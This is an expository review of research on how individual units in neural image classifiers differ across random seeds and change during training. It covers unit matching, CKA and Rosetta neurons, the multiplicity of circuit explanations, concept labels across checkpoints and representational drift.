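| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

ReLU(−x) and ReLU(1 − x) are both most active at −1, so a researcher who looked only at the strongest exemplar might label both "negative numbers". The label fits only ReLU(−x), because ReLU(1 − x) is active on nearly the whole range. At x = 0.5, setting ReLU(−x) to zero leaves the first network's output at 0.5, while setting ReLU(1 − x) to zero lowers the second network's output to 0.

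The two networks agree only for x from −1 to 1. At x = 2, the first gives 2 and the second gives 3. Two classifiers that agree on every test photograph could likewise disagree on unusual ones, and only inspecting their inner workings would reveal that risk in advance.

### Matching units across seeds

The |x| networks are constructed examples, so they don't show what training does. In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues trained four copies of a slightly modified AlexNet on ImageNet from different starting weights. The copies' accuracies were all between 58.65 and 58.84 per cent. The researchers compared each unit in one copy with every unit in the same layer of another by correlating their activations over ImageNet's validation photographs, at the same positions in both activation maps. Rescaling a unit's activations doesn't change the correlation, and comparing every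 pair can find matching units even if the copies have them in a different order.

They then paired the units in two ways. The first matched each unit with its most correlated counterpart, even if several units shared it. The second gave each unit a partner of its own and maximised the total correlation. The two methods agreed for many units, but where they differed, the second often gave much worse pairs. This may be because one network uses, for example, six units for faces and the other uses five, which leaves the sixth unit with an almost unrelated partner.

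| Convolutional layer | Units with no counterpart above a correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|
| First | 17% |
| Second | 37% |
| Third | 63% |
| Fourth | 92% |
| Fifth | 75% |

A correlation of 0.5 is a lenient standard, since one unit then accounts for only a quarter of the variation in the other, yet just 8 per cent of units in the fourth layer met it. But the test is strict in another way, because two channels that mark the same edge a few pixels apart may hardly correlate. Li and colleagues also tried mutual information, which can detect relationships that correlation misses, and found much the same pairs.

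To test whether groups of units correspond where single units don't, the researchers predicted each unit's activation in one copy from a weighted sum of the units in another, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero. A reasonably good prediction needed an average of 4.7 units in the first layer and 2.5 in the second. From the third layer on, the predictions were poor even without the penalty. The researchers did not know why, and could not rule out that good predictions existed but their method had failed to find them. Barrett and colleagues' summary was that individual neurons differed but groups of them overlapped. These predictions give that summary good support only in the first two layers.

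### Matching groups with a cutoff

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, defined exactly when a group of units in one network matches a group in another. They listed each unit's activations on all the test pictures. Two groups match if weighted sums of each group's lists can reproduce every list in the other group within a set error. That error is at most ε times the list's length as a vector, where the researcher chooses ε. To find the largest match, a program starts with every unit and drops those whose lists can't be reproduced this closely. Dropping one unit can make another fail, so the program repeats this step until none do. The score is the share of units that remain.

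The score can depend heavily on ε, as the |x| networks show. On the inputs −1, 0 and 1, ReLU(x) gives the list (0, 0, 1), ReLU(−x) gives (1, 0, 0) and ReLU(1 − x) gives (2, 1, 0). The closest linear combination of the first network's units to (2, 1, 0) is (2, 0, 0), which misses by 1, or 0.45 times the vector length of (2, 1, 0), √5. The second network's units miss (1, 0, 0) by the same proportion. If ε is 0.3, only ReLU(x) remains in each network and the score is 0.5. If ε is 0.5, all the units remain and the score is 1.

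Wang and colleagues trained five networks from different seeds for each of several VGG and ResNet designs, on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. Most convolutional layers had very low similarity scores, almost zero in the deeper networks. Layers near the input scored higher, as did layers near the output in the more accurate networks. The researchers attribute the higher scores to the networks sharing the same input images and correct classes. Even in these layers, hardly any small groups of units matched.

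Wang and colleagues left open whether the networks had learned different things or whether subspace matching is a poor measure. *Non-uniqueness phenomenon of object representation in modelling IT cortex* (Dong, Liu and Hu, 2019) provides some evidence that the measure is poor. Dong and colleagues took pairs of equally accurate networks that differed in their starting weights and measured how well the second-to-last layer of one predicted that of the other, without any cutoff. Linear prediction accounted for 63 to 88 per cent of the variance on average in networks trained on CIFAR-10, and for 54 to 66 per cent on CIFAR-100. If a weighted sum accounts for 80 per cent of the squared length of a unit's list of activations, the remaining distance is √0.2, or about 0.45, of its length. That unit would fail to match if ε were 0.3, so two layers can overlap a great deal and still score zero. But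 Dong and colleagues studied different networks and only one layer of each, so this may not fully explain Wang's results.

Dong and colleagues also argued that accuracy alone can never determine the activations. A second network could apply an increasing function to the first network's logits, so that 4 and 1 become 8 and 1. The predicted class would stay the same for every picture, but no linear transformation would turn one set of logits into the other, and the same can be true of activations in the preceding layer. The argument is correct, but training minimises a loss that depends on probabilities, and in this example the probability of the first class rises from 0.95 to 0.999. Training may therefore rule out many of the alternatives that accuracy allows. When Dong and colleagues trained a network towards such transformed activations, linear prediction accounted for only 51 per cent of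 the variance, less than for any of the CIFAR-10 pairs that differed only in their starting weights.

Two networks that are each right 59 per cent of the time can be right about different photographs, so some difference between their units is to be expected. Dong and colleagues repeated their measurement using only pictures that the networks classified correctly, and the result hardly changed.

### Measures that ignore rotation

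Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Simon Kornblith and co-authors introduced in 2019, usually finds more agreement than unit matching does, because it doesn't compare units. It compares which pictures each layer treats as similar. The simplest version works as follows:

1. Subtract each unit's average over all the pictures from its activations.
2. For every two pictures i and j, multiply their activations unit by unit and add up the products. The result, K_ij, is high if the layer responds to the two pictures in the same way.
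3. Do the same for the other network's layer to get L_ij.
4. Compare the two tables:

CKA = Σ K_ij L_ij / √(Σ K_ij² × Σ L_ij²).

The score is 1 if the two tables are the same or differ only by a constant factor.

Suppose that after the first step a layer with two units has activations of (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) on four pictures. A second network has the same activations rotated by 45 degrees, which gives (0.71, 0.71), (−0.71, −0.71), (−0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Multiplying the activations for the first and second pictures unit by unit and adding the products gives −1 in both networks, and doing the same for the first and third pictures gives 0 in both. The other sums also match, so CKA is exactly 1. Yet no unit in one network has a correlation of more than 0.71 with any unit in the other.

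The gap widens with more units. If a rotation spreads each unit evenly over n uncorrelated units with equal variance, the correlations between old and new units are 1/√n, which is 0.5 for four units and 0.25 for sixteen. None of these units would have a counterpart under the standard Li and colleagues used, but the CKA score would indicate perfect agreement.

Rotating a layer can make its units harder to label. CKA would give a score of 1 when comparing Bau and colleagues' AlexNet layer with its rotated version, even though the rotated version detected far fewer concepts. Even the two |x| networks score 0.96 on the inputs −1, 0 and 1. A high CKA score between two networks is therefore no reason to expect that a label for a unit in one will apply to any unit in the other.

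CKA is stricter than unit-by-unit correlation when a single unit is rescaled. Multiplying the first unit's activations in the four-picture example by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's outputs unchanged, and the unit's new activations correlate perfectly with its old ones. But the CKA between the layer before and after the change is only 0.71, because the enlarged unit now dominates the table.

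Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, point out that choosing such a measure means choosing which differences to ignore. Linear regression ignores any reversible linear transformation, while Procrustes analysis ignores only rotations and reflections. Two layers can therefore be identical under a measure that ignores many transformations but different under one that ignores fewer.

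They also distinguish two kinds of similarity. Two layers are representationally similar if they contain the same information about the picture, and functionally similar if they contain the same information about the class. Representational similarity guarantees functional similarity, but not the reverse. For example, if one cat-and-dog classifier keeps track of fur colour and another discards it, both may still have all the information they need to tell cats from dogs. The two |x| networks are representationally identical, because x can be recovered from either pair of units and the definition doesn't depend on which unit carries the information.

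### Training a network to be less selective

Instead of leaving the differences to the seed, Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos changed one property of the units on purpose. Facebook AI's *Easy-to-interpret neurons may hinder learning in deep neural networks* (2020) is their summary of the work. They added a term for class selectivity to the loss, which one can write as

loss = cross-entropy − α × mean class selectivity.

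A positive α rewards units for preferring one class, and a negative α penalises them for it. Suppose two networks both have a cross-entropy of 2, but their mean selectivities are 0.4 and 0.1. With α = −1, their losses are 2.4 and 2.1, so training favours the less selective one.

In a ResNet18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, penalising selectivity could raise test accuracy by over 2 per cent, while rewarding it quickly lowered accuracy. The less selective networks also coped better with blur and noise, but were easier to fool with images altered for that purpose.

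Leavitt and Morcos argue that if a network without "cat neurons" recognises cats equally well, researchers shouldn't try to understand networks by focusing on cat neurons. Their experiment shows that a classifier can work without highly selective units, but not that an ordinary classifier makes no use of the ones it has. Zhou and colleagues' network relied on its bed channel to recognise many youth hostels, even if another network could recognise them without one. The penalty also applies only to class selectivity, so a network trained with it could still contain many units that people can describe, such as wheel detectors.

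### Units that recur

Some neurons reappear in independently trained networks. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, call them Rosetta neurons and count them in models of different sizes. They run the same inputs through two models and correlate the activations of every neuron in one with those of every neuron in the other. A pair counts if each neuron is the other's closest match. The models are all transformers, so the results may not apply to convolutional networks.

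For vision, the researchers compared models that generate images with models from three families trained on images in other ways, including OpenCLIP and DINOv2. They used 50,000 generated images. The number of recurring neurons R grew with the average number of neurons x in the two models according to a power law,

R = c x^α,

with α between about 0.5 and 0.7. If α is 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many recurring ones, so their share of all neurons falls by 60 per cent. The models ranged from about 40,000 neurons to 600,000, and over that range the share would fall to roughly a third of its starting value. Language models followed the same pattern. Untrained models had very few matches, with no consistent trend, so the method alone doesn't produce the growth.

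Dravid and colleagues explain the falling share by competition for a limited number of neurons. They assume superposition, and that a pattern's importance declines with its rank r in proportion to r^(−β), where β is greater than 1. Giving a pattern a neuron that responds to hardly anything else helps the network, but with diminishing returns, and the total amount of such isolation available is proportional to the number of neurons. The best allocation gives the pattern of rank r an isolation of

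s = (r₀/r)^β − 1

up to a cutoff rank r₀, and none beyond it. With β = 2, the total (integrated from rank 1 to r₀) is (r₀ − 1)². A budget of 100 therefore reaches rank 11, and a budget of 400 reaches only rank 21. Four times as many neurons give about twice as many patterns a fairly clean neuron, and the remaining neurons mix patterns in ways that differ between networks.

The allocation also implies that neurons for important patterns become cleaner as models grow. In the example, the isolation of the first pattern rises from 120 to 440. To test this, the researchers gave GPT-5.4, a language model that can also read images, the 20 images that most strongly activated each of several hundred OpenCLIP neurons and asked whether they shared a single visual feature. As model size increased, the proportion of neurons whose images GPT-5.4 judged to share a feature rose among recurring neurons and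 fell among the others. Like other judgements based on exemplars, these don't cover lower activations.

The definition of a recurring neuron is also loose, because it sets no minimum correlation. Two neurons can be each other's closest match and still behave rather differently. Even so, the result gives researchers some idea of when a finding might generalise. A neuron with a clear theme is more likely to recur than one without, but recurring neurons reveal less about a randomly chosen neuron as models get larger.

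### When the function determines the representation

Many networks can compute the same function, but training might reach only a few of them. Braun and colleagues worked out what determines the hidden activations in a network simple enough to analyse exactly, with two layers of weights and no ReLU:

ŷ = W₂W₁x.

The hidden activations are W₁x, and the output is W₂W₁x. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves every output the same, because Q⁻¹Q cancels. With enough hidden units, the hidden activations can therefore take almost any form. Braun and colleagues chose the weights so that the hidden activations, plotted as points, formed a picture of an elephant, while the network still performed its task perfectly.

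They then asked which further requirements would uniquely determine the table of similarities between inputs. CKA compares these tables after centring the activations.

| Requirement in addition to the lowest training error | Does it fix which inputs the hidden layer treats as similar? |
|---|---|
| None | No |
| Lowest error on a second set of data | No |
| Least sensitivity to noise in the inputs | No |
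| Least sensitivity to noise in the weights | Yes |
| Smallest weights overall | Yes |

A network with one hidden unit shows why noise in the weights matters. If the network has to multiply its input by 4, its two weights must satisfy w₁w₂ = 4. A small error in w₁ is multiplied by w₂ before it reaches the output, and a small error in w₂ is multiplied by w₁. With an input of 1, the expected squared error therefore grows with w₁² + w₂². This sum is 8 for weights of 2 and 2, 17 for 1 and 4, and about 64 for 0.5 and 8. A network that has to withstand such noise therefore cannot rescale its hidden activations freely, and a larger network cannot carry irrelevant information either.

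But it can still rotate them, because a rotation doesn't change the size of the weights or activations. So even the strictest requirements in the table fix only the similarities between inputs, not what any single unit responds to. This result applies to linear networks, where nothing distinguishes a unit from any other direction. In a network with ReLUs, which act on each unit separately, training might restrict the units further, but the analysis doesn't show by how much.

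Braun and colleagues checked part of the result in ReLU networks with 1,024 hidden units, trained to recognise handwritten digits. They reshaped one network's hidden activations on 1,024 digits into a picture of two elephants without changing its classification of any training image. They also rescaled units, duplicated them or added idle ones without changing any output. When they added noise to the weights, the altered networks lost accuracy sooner than the originals, although the duplicated units partly averaged out the noise.

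Many training procedures penalise large weights, and gradient descent seems to tend towards small ones even without a penalty. Networks that differ only in their random seeds are therefore likely to resemble each other more than the full range of possible solutions would suggest, at least in which pictures produce similar activations.

### Several explanations of one network

It would be a more serious problem if one network had several conflicting explanations that all passed the same tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such cases in networks small enough to search completely. One of their networks had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. A network could compute XOR either by checking that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true, or by checking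 for the first without the second and for the second without the first.

The researchers listed every circuit in the network, meaning every set of units and connections that leads from the inputs to the output. Of these, 85 gave all the right answers with the rest of the network removed. For each of these 85, the researchers listed the ways to interpret its units as logical operations such as AND and OR, and found about 536 on average, or 45,543 altogether. They also took two algorithms for XOR and searched the network for units that could stand for each algorithm's intermediate steps. Units counted as a match only if changing them affected the output exactly as changing those steps would. Both algorithms had matches, and there were 159 ways to locate them in the network.

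Widening the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to about four tasks. A larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

Some of these explanations are compatible. If two units can stand in for each other, a circuit with either or both works, and one account of the pair covers all three circuits. Counting each circuit that works on its own as a separate explanation therefore treats redundancy as disagreement. The logical interpretations are harder to reconcile, because two algorithms with different steps can't both completely describe what the same units do.

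XOR also has only four combinations of inputs, so an explanation has very little behaviour to match. An image classifier has far more, which should rule out many candidate explanations, but it also has far more units from which to build them. Nobody can list all the candidates for a real classifier, so it isn't known which effect is stronger.

Researchers may be able to tell whether two networks work in the same way without first determining how either one works. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, make variants of each network by altering parts that don't affect its behaviour on the task. If the two networks use the same method, a variant's activations should be as similar to one network's as to the other's. Their score is 1 if the activations don't show which network a variant came from, and 0 if each variant always resembles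 its own original more closely.

Sun and Toneva tried this on small transformers that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 once. Four of their algorithms sort the list first, and the other two count to detect repeats. They trained 100 networks for each algorithm, and all 600 were more than 96 per cent accurate. Networks with the same algorithm had high scores. The average score was 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms. Activations can therefore reveal a difference in method that can't be seen from accuracy. But Sun and Toneva built these networks around known algorithms, and image classifiers may not follow such definite algorithms.

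### Whether multiplicity defeats explanation

Wang and colleagues ask how anyone can interpret a network if every starting point leads to a different representation. A sceptic might go further and say that the units are arbitrary results of the random seed, so studying them cannot explain how classifiers recognise objects.

Inspecting the units of one classifier doesn't show how classifiers work in general. In the fourth layer of the AlexNets that Li and colleagues trained, 92 per cent of units had no reasonable counterpart in another of the networks. If a study of one network concluded that AlexNets have a unit for some pattern, it would probably be wrong about the next network. Accuracy can't support such a claim either, because a network may recognise cats without a unit for ears, just as a network can compute |x| without a unit that is active only for negative numbers.

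But the argument doesn't work against an account of one particular network. If one of Sun and Toneva's transformers counts, that is still true when another one sorts. In the first |x| network, removing ReLU(−x) makes the output zero for every negative number, even though the second network has no such unit.

Some findings about units can also hold across networks that don't have matching units. Zhou and colleagues' rule for predicting which class a unit's removal will harm most did far better than chance on copies of AlexNet that they hadn't used to fit it. The rule works without matching units as long as the relation between what a unit responds to and which class its removal harms most is similar across networks. Testing such a rule requires several networks, but most of the single-unit studies described so far used one trained copy of each design.

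When explanations of the same network conflict, there is reason to run more experiments. Two explanations that have passed the same tests will usually predict different results for some other intervention, such as changing two units together or using an image unlike those already tested. If no experiment could distinguish them, they would be equally useful for predicting or repairing the network. Méloux and colleagues accept that a unique explanation may be unnecessary for these purposes, though not for someone who wants to know what the network is really doing. They compare competing explanations to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but predict the same experimental results.

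## How activations change during training

Networks trained from different seeds have different units, and a single network's units also change as it trains. Researchers study this by saving copies of the weights during training, called checkpoints, and repeating the same measurement on each one. Units are easier to match across checkpoints than across seeds, because channel 12 at one checkpoint developed from channel 12 at the previous one. But what channel 12 responds to can change, sometimes while accuracy stays the same.

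### Following a unit from one checkpoint to the next

The test pictures must be the same at every checkpoint, since a change of pictures could be mistaken for a change in the unit. The researcher can then collect the unit's exemplars again, relabel it, or correlate its activations with those at the final checkpoint. These methods can give different estimates of how much the unit has changed.

Zeiler and Fergus examined randomly chosen channels from each layer of their 2013 network at eight points between epochs 1 and 64, where an epoch is one pass through the training data. At each point, they found the training photograph that activated each channel most strongly and projected that activation back to pixels. The resulting pictures settled within a few epochs for the lower layers, but developed only after 40 to 50 epochs for the upper layers. They took this as a reason to train networks until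 they have fully converged.

Some of the pictures changed abruptly between checkpoints. Zeiler and Fergus warn that these jumps occur when a different image becomes the channel's strongest activator. Suppose image A gives a channel an activation of 5.1 and image B gives 5.0, and after more training the two values swap. The picture changes completely, perhaps from a dog's face to a car wheel, although the channel has barely changed. If two other images give 2 and 0 at both checkpoints, the correlation between the old and new activations is above 0.999.

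Conversely, image A may remain the strongest while the channel's responses to thousands of weaker images change, and a picture based on A alone would reveal little of this. Correlating activations over all the test images avoids both problems, but it doesn't show what the channel responds to.

### Concept labels during training

In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) labelled the units in an AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer at successive checkpoints. The network was learning to recognise scenes from 2.4 million photographs. Units that matched objects and parts of objects began to appear after about 10,000 batches of 256 photographs, or roughly one pass through the full set.

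The researchers found no sign that units matched textures or materials before they matched objects. But some units changed which object they matched. Two first matched roads, and later one matched cars and the other aeroplanes. Another unit matched snowy mountains after only 2,446 batches.

A change in a unit's label or top image can exaggerate how much the unit has changed. Network Dissection labels a unit with its best-scoring concept if that score is above 0.04. If a unit's score for "road" falls from 0.051 to 0.050 while its score for "car" rises from 0.050 to 0.051, its label changes from "road" to "car". If a unit's best score rises from 0.039 to 0.041, the unit gains a label and the count of labelled units goes up by one.

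Zhou and colleagues also fine-tuned trained networks, which means training them further on a different task. When they moved an AlexNet from ImageNet's objects to scenes, 139 of the 256 units in the fifth layer kept their concept, and 135 did in the opposite direction. Most of the 117 units that changed in the move to scenes kept something of their old concept. The new concept had a similar shape for 47 units, a similar texture for 31 and similar colours for 18, while 13 units moved to a similar type of object and 8 had no clear connection. One unit's label changed from white dogs to "white", then to "crystalline" and finally to waterfalls.

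Khan, Oikarinen and Weng (2023), in *Concept-Monitor*, reached a different conclusion about textures. They trained a ResNet-18 on scenes and used CLIP-Dissect to label its units after the first epoch, at epoch 10 and at the final epoch, 39. At first the units in its last group of layers responded to lines, patterns and textures, and object and scene labels appeared only later. The difference in labelling method probably doesn't explain the disagreement with Zhou and colleagues, because Khan and colleagues report consistent results with Network Dissection. The two networks had different designs, so the order in which concepts appear may depend on the network.

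Concept-Monitor shows gradual change by placing each unit on a map of word meanings. A language model turns every concept word into a list of numbers, and a unit's position is the average of these lists, weighted by how well each word fits the unit. A unit that fits only "striped" and "stairs", and fits both equally well, lies halfway between them. If "stairs" gradually fits better, the unit moves towards it instead of jumping when the label changes.

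The units started close together on this map and spread out, mostly in the early epochs. Khan and colleagues followed three units closely, and two of them kept their positions and concepts for the last 30 epochs. Three units are too few to show how common this stability is.

### Returning units to an earlier state

Labels show that a unit has changed, but not whether the change helps the classifier. Park, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Evolution in Deep Learning Training*, tested this with a system named ConceptEvo. It first builds a shared map of units from different networks and epochs:

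1. Take a fully trained network and find the ten images that activate each unit most strongly.
2. Give each unit a position, so that units with many of these images in common lie close together.
3. Give each image a position, so that the average position of a unit's ten images is close to the unit's own.
4. Place a unit from any other network or epoch at the average position of its strongest images.

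In a test of the map, 260 online participants saw image patches for groups of six units, five of them neighbours on the map and one chosen at random, and selected the units that seemed to belong together. Their choices separated neighbours from the randomly chosen units with an AUC of 0.90 for units from one network and 0.86 for units from different networks and epochs, where 0.5 is chance. People therefore see neighbours on the map as similar, at least in the images that activate them most.

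ConceptEvo then estimates whether a unit's change between two epochs helps the network recognise a class. For each picture of the class, it calculates

S = g × (a_new − a_old),

where a_old and a_new are the unit's activations at the two epochs, and g is the rate at which the class's logit rises with the activation at the earlier epoch. (For a convolutional channel, it adds up these products over the whole activation map.) The unit's importance is the share of pictures for which S is positive. In a VGG16, one unit changed from responding to orange circles to responding to hands, and its importance for the class "bow tie" was 0.92. That seemed odd until the researchers looked at the photographs and found that over 70 per cent of them showed a person wearing the bow tie.

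To test these scores, Park and colleagues ran the later network with some units' activations replaced by those from the earlier epoch. Reverting a unit this way removes only what it has gained since that epoch, rather than everything it contributes, as ablation does. If the ear channel in the two-channel classifier had an activation of 2 earlier and has 3 now, reverting it lowers the probability of "cat" to 0.73, while ablating it lowers the probability to 0.12.

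Researchers reverted units to their state from earlier in training for 100 randomly chosen ImageNet classes in a VGG16, an InceptionV3 and a ConvNeXt. For each class, they divided every layer's units into four equal groups by importance and reverted one group at a time. For the VGG16, they reverted units at epoch 21 to their state at epoch 5, and units at epoch 207 to their state at epoch 21. Reverting the most important quarter lowered accuracy the most. Reverting a random quarter lowered accuracy less than reverting the second most important quarter, but more than reverting the third. Reverting the least important quarter sometimes raised accuracy.

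The comparison with random units is good evidence that the scores identify changes the network later relies on. It doesn't show that each change improved recognition when it happened, because the later layers were also training and adapted to the unit's new activations. For example, if a unit doubled its activations while the next layer halved its weights on that unit, the two changes would cancel out and recognition would stay the same, but reversing only the first change would cause errors.

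Park and colleagues also followed networks whose training went badly. In a VGG16 trained with five times the normal learning rate, the units lost nearly all their variety between epochs 12 and 13, and 40 more epochs didn't restore it. An InceptionV3 with too high a learning rate also lost accuracy sharply, at epoch 70, but its units had stayed more varied, and it recovered within a few epochs. If that pattern held more widely, the variety of the units could help engineers decide whether to stop a failing run.

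### The order in which layers settle

Zeiler and Fergus judged by eye that lower layers settle first. *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) measured this with a similarity score that compares two whole layers. For each layer, the method keeps the combinations of units that account for 99 per cent of the variance and discards the rest as mostly noise. It then finds the weighted sums of the two layers' combinations that correlate most strongly, and averages the correlations.

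One study trained a convolutional network and a ResNet on CIFAR-10, and compared every layer at many points in training with every layer of the finished network. Layers near the input reached their final form first, and the others followed roughly in order, except for the very top layers. These may differ because they have to separate the same ten classes at every checkpoint where accuracy is high.

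Raghu and colleagues also tested the finding by changing how they trained the network. They stopped updating the layers one by one, from lowest to highest, at evenly spaced points in training. In a ten-layer network trained for 100 epochs, for example, the third layer would stop changing at epoch 30. Accuracy on new pictures seemed to improve slightly, and training took less computation. Accuracy should have fallen if the lower layers still had something important to learn.

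Like CKA, this score ignores rotations, but it also ignores every other reversible linear transformation, so individual units can keep changing after their layer has settled. If the third layer settles by epoch 30, its information has stopped changing, but a label given to one of its units at that point could be out of date by the end of training.

Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, tracked dictionary elements instead of layers. They trained a small 12-layer vision transformer on ImageNet for 300 epochs, and trained a separate sparse autoencoder for each layer at each of many epochs. The autoencoders used only the activations of the class token, which gathers information from the whole image for classification.

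The researchers took an element from one layer and epoch and tested whether the same pattern appears in other layers and epochs. They applied the original autoencoder to the other layer or epoch and checked whether the element ranked the test images in the same order. They also looked for the most similar element in the autoencoder trained on that other layer or epoch. They kept the higher of the two rank correlations, because a pattern can persist in a form that the original autoencoder can't detect, and a new autoencoder can fail to find a pattern that is still there.

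They could then see whether a pattern moved between layers. For example, a pattern equally detectable in layers 6 and 8 early in training has its centre at layer 7. If it is later equally detectable in layers 4 and 5, its centre has moved 2.5 layers towards the input, to 4.5. In the parts of training where migration was strongest, the average movement was about 2.5 layers. Most migration happened early and towards the input, and at most 4 per cent of the elements from any layer and epoch moved more than one layer deeper.

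Järve and colleagues found that patterns in the deeper layers settled earlier and more firmly than those in the shallow layers, which seems to contradict Raghu and colleagues. But they call a pattern stable if it stays at about the same depth, whereas Raghu and colleagues ask whether a layer's activations match their final form. A pattern could stay in layer 10 throughout training while layer 10 as a whole kept changing. The two studies also used different kinds of network.

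The elements also became more specific to single classes. Järve and colleagues counted an element as class-specific if its activation for one class was more than twice its activation for any other.

| Epoch | Elements examined | Specific to one class | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 825 | 70 | 8% |
| 100 | 959 | 259 | 27% |
| 200 | 1,308 | 401 | 31% |
| 300 | 1,406 | 461 | 33% |

Järve and colleagues used one training run per dataset and stopped training the autoencoders before they fully converged. Autoencoders with different seeds can also find different elements in identical activations, so some patterns that seem to vanish may still be in the network. Taking the higher of two correlations only partly solves this problem.

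Another problem is that small changes add up when elements are tracked through a chain of checkpoints. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026), a study of language models, pairs the elements of each checkpoint with those of the next to maximise the total correlation, which makes it possible to trace an element's descendants to the end of training. A correlation is the cosine of an angle, and a correlation of 0.9 corresponds to about 26 degrees. Three such steps in the same direction reduce the correlation with the original to about 0.22, and a fourth makes it negative, even though each consecutive pair looks like a good match.

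A crosscoder learns one shared dictionary for all the checkpoints, with a separate set of weights to reconstruct each checkpoint's activations, so dictionary elements don't have to be matched from one checkpoint to the next. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) uses crosscoders to track these elements while a network learns a series of tasks, but warns against treating them as the network's true features.

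### Selective units in early training

Removing a trained network's most class-selective units often does little damage to its overall accuracy, so it is unclear why training produces them. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, looked for an explanation in the first few epochs. They trained ten ResNet-50s on ImageNet for 90 epochs and calculated every channel's class selectivity after each epoch. Selectivity rose sharply in all four of the network's layer groups during the first epoch. In the first three groups, it then fell quickly over the next few epochs and slowly levelled off, while in the last group it stayed high.

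The researchers then removed channels at different epochs, starting with the most selective. Accuracy is low early in training, so they expressed each result as a percentage of the network's accuracy at that epoch. In the first and third groups, removing selective channels did more damage in early epochs than in later ones. This pattern was less clear in the second group. Removing channels in random order did about the same damage at every epoch.

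However, in these three groups, removing random channels did more damage than removing selective ones at every epoch, even though the selective channels mattered more early in training than later. Removing selective channels did more damage only in the last group.

In a second experiment, Ranadive and colleagues tested whether the network needs selective channels to learn. They added a strong penalty on selectivity in the first three groups to the loss, and varied the epoch at which the penalty began.

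| Penalty on selectivity | Accuracy compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|
| From the start of training | Clearly lower |
| From the end of the first epoch, or later | About the same |
| During the first few epochs only | Lower at first, then slowly recovers over more than 20 epochs |

The first epoch therefore seems to matter most. Ranadive and colleagues suggest that selective channels provide a crude shortcut. A ResNet has skip connections, which carry activations past some of its layers unchanged. If a channel in an early layer happens to respond more to fire engines than to other classes, the skip connections can carry that signal almost directly to the logits before the layers in between have learned anything useful. Consistent with this, the first group's activations resembled those of the final layers much more during the first few epochs than later.

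The penalty experiment doesn't establish the shortcut explanation, though it is plausible. A network that has barely started training may be easy to disrupt, and Ranadive and colleagues did not compare their penalty with an equally strong one on something unrelated to selectivity. Strongly rewarding selectivity in the first four epochs also reduced accuracy. They infer that the network normally learns about the right amount of selectivity, but accuracy would also fall if any strong interference at that stage did harm. A weak penalty made little difference, even when applied from the start of training.

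Still, the experiment shows why a unit's role in learning can differ from its role in the finished network. Suppose the early channel for fire engines helped later layers learn to detect ladders and red paint, but they no longer need it. Ablation measures only what a network uses at one checkpoint, so removing the channel from the finished network would have no effect, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that it had never mattered. Suppressing the channel from the start would test whether it helped the network learn, but even if this ruined training, it wouldn't show that the finished network still uses the channel.

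### Change after accuracy levels off

A classifier's units may keep changing after its accuracy stops rising. Neuroscientists have observed something similar in brains, where the cells active during a familiar task can change over days or weeks while the animal performs equally well. *Learning continually with representational drift* (2025) defines representational drift as a change in how a network represents a task without a change in its performance on that task. The change must also not be mean-reverting, meaning that it doesn't just vary around an average. A unit whose activation for the same picture goes 5, 5.2, 4.9, 5.1 is only fluctuating, while one that goes 5, 4, 2.5, 1 is drifting.

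Drift is possible because many sets of weights compute the same function. If training slowly rotates a layer and the next layer compensates, two units' activations for one picture could go from 1 and 0 to 0 and 1. *Summary statistics of learning link changing neural representations to behavior* (2025) points out that such a rotation can completely reorganise what single units respond to without affecting behaviour.

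Braun and colleagues simulated this in their linear networks by making random weight changes that left the network's function the same. They had fitted a linear decoder, a weighted sum of the hidden activations that gives the answer, to the starting network. The decoder quickly became inaccurate as the weights changed, although the network still gave the right answers. A label for a unit could go out of date in the same way.

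Ordinary training can also produce drift. *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations* (2025) describes a linear autoencoder that learned to reproduce handwritten digits from only two hidden units. Between training steps 16,000 and 100,000, the hidden activations for the digits rotated. The paper attributes this to parts of the input that the task doesn't need, which add noise to every weight update. When the hidden layer is as wide as the input, no part of the input is left over and the drift disappears.

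A network with ReLUs can't rotate its activations so freely, and the evidence from networks closer to real classifiers is less direct. *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift* (2026) describes a vision network that learned several tasks one after another. Its activations for the first task changed considerably, while its accuracy on that task stayed high. A penalty that held the old activations in place also preserved this accuracy, but it made the network worse at learning new tasks. This example shows that activations can change while accuracy stays high, but the network was learning new tasks at the time.

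Existing results suggest, but do not establish, that units are stable in a classifier trained on one task. Two of Khan and colleagues' units kept their labels for 30 epochs, and Järve and colleagues saw little migration late in training. But they also lowered the learning rate steadily towards the end, as is common, and smaller steps change every unit less. Zhou and colleagues kept counting concepts for ten times as long as they trained their standard AlexNet, but a count can stay constant while units exchange labels. Järve and colleagues also cite earlier work by Sharon and Dar, in which deeper layers of both convolutional networks and vision transformers sometimes changed more when training was long.

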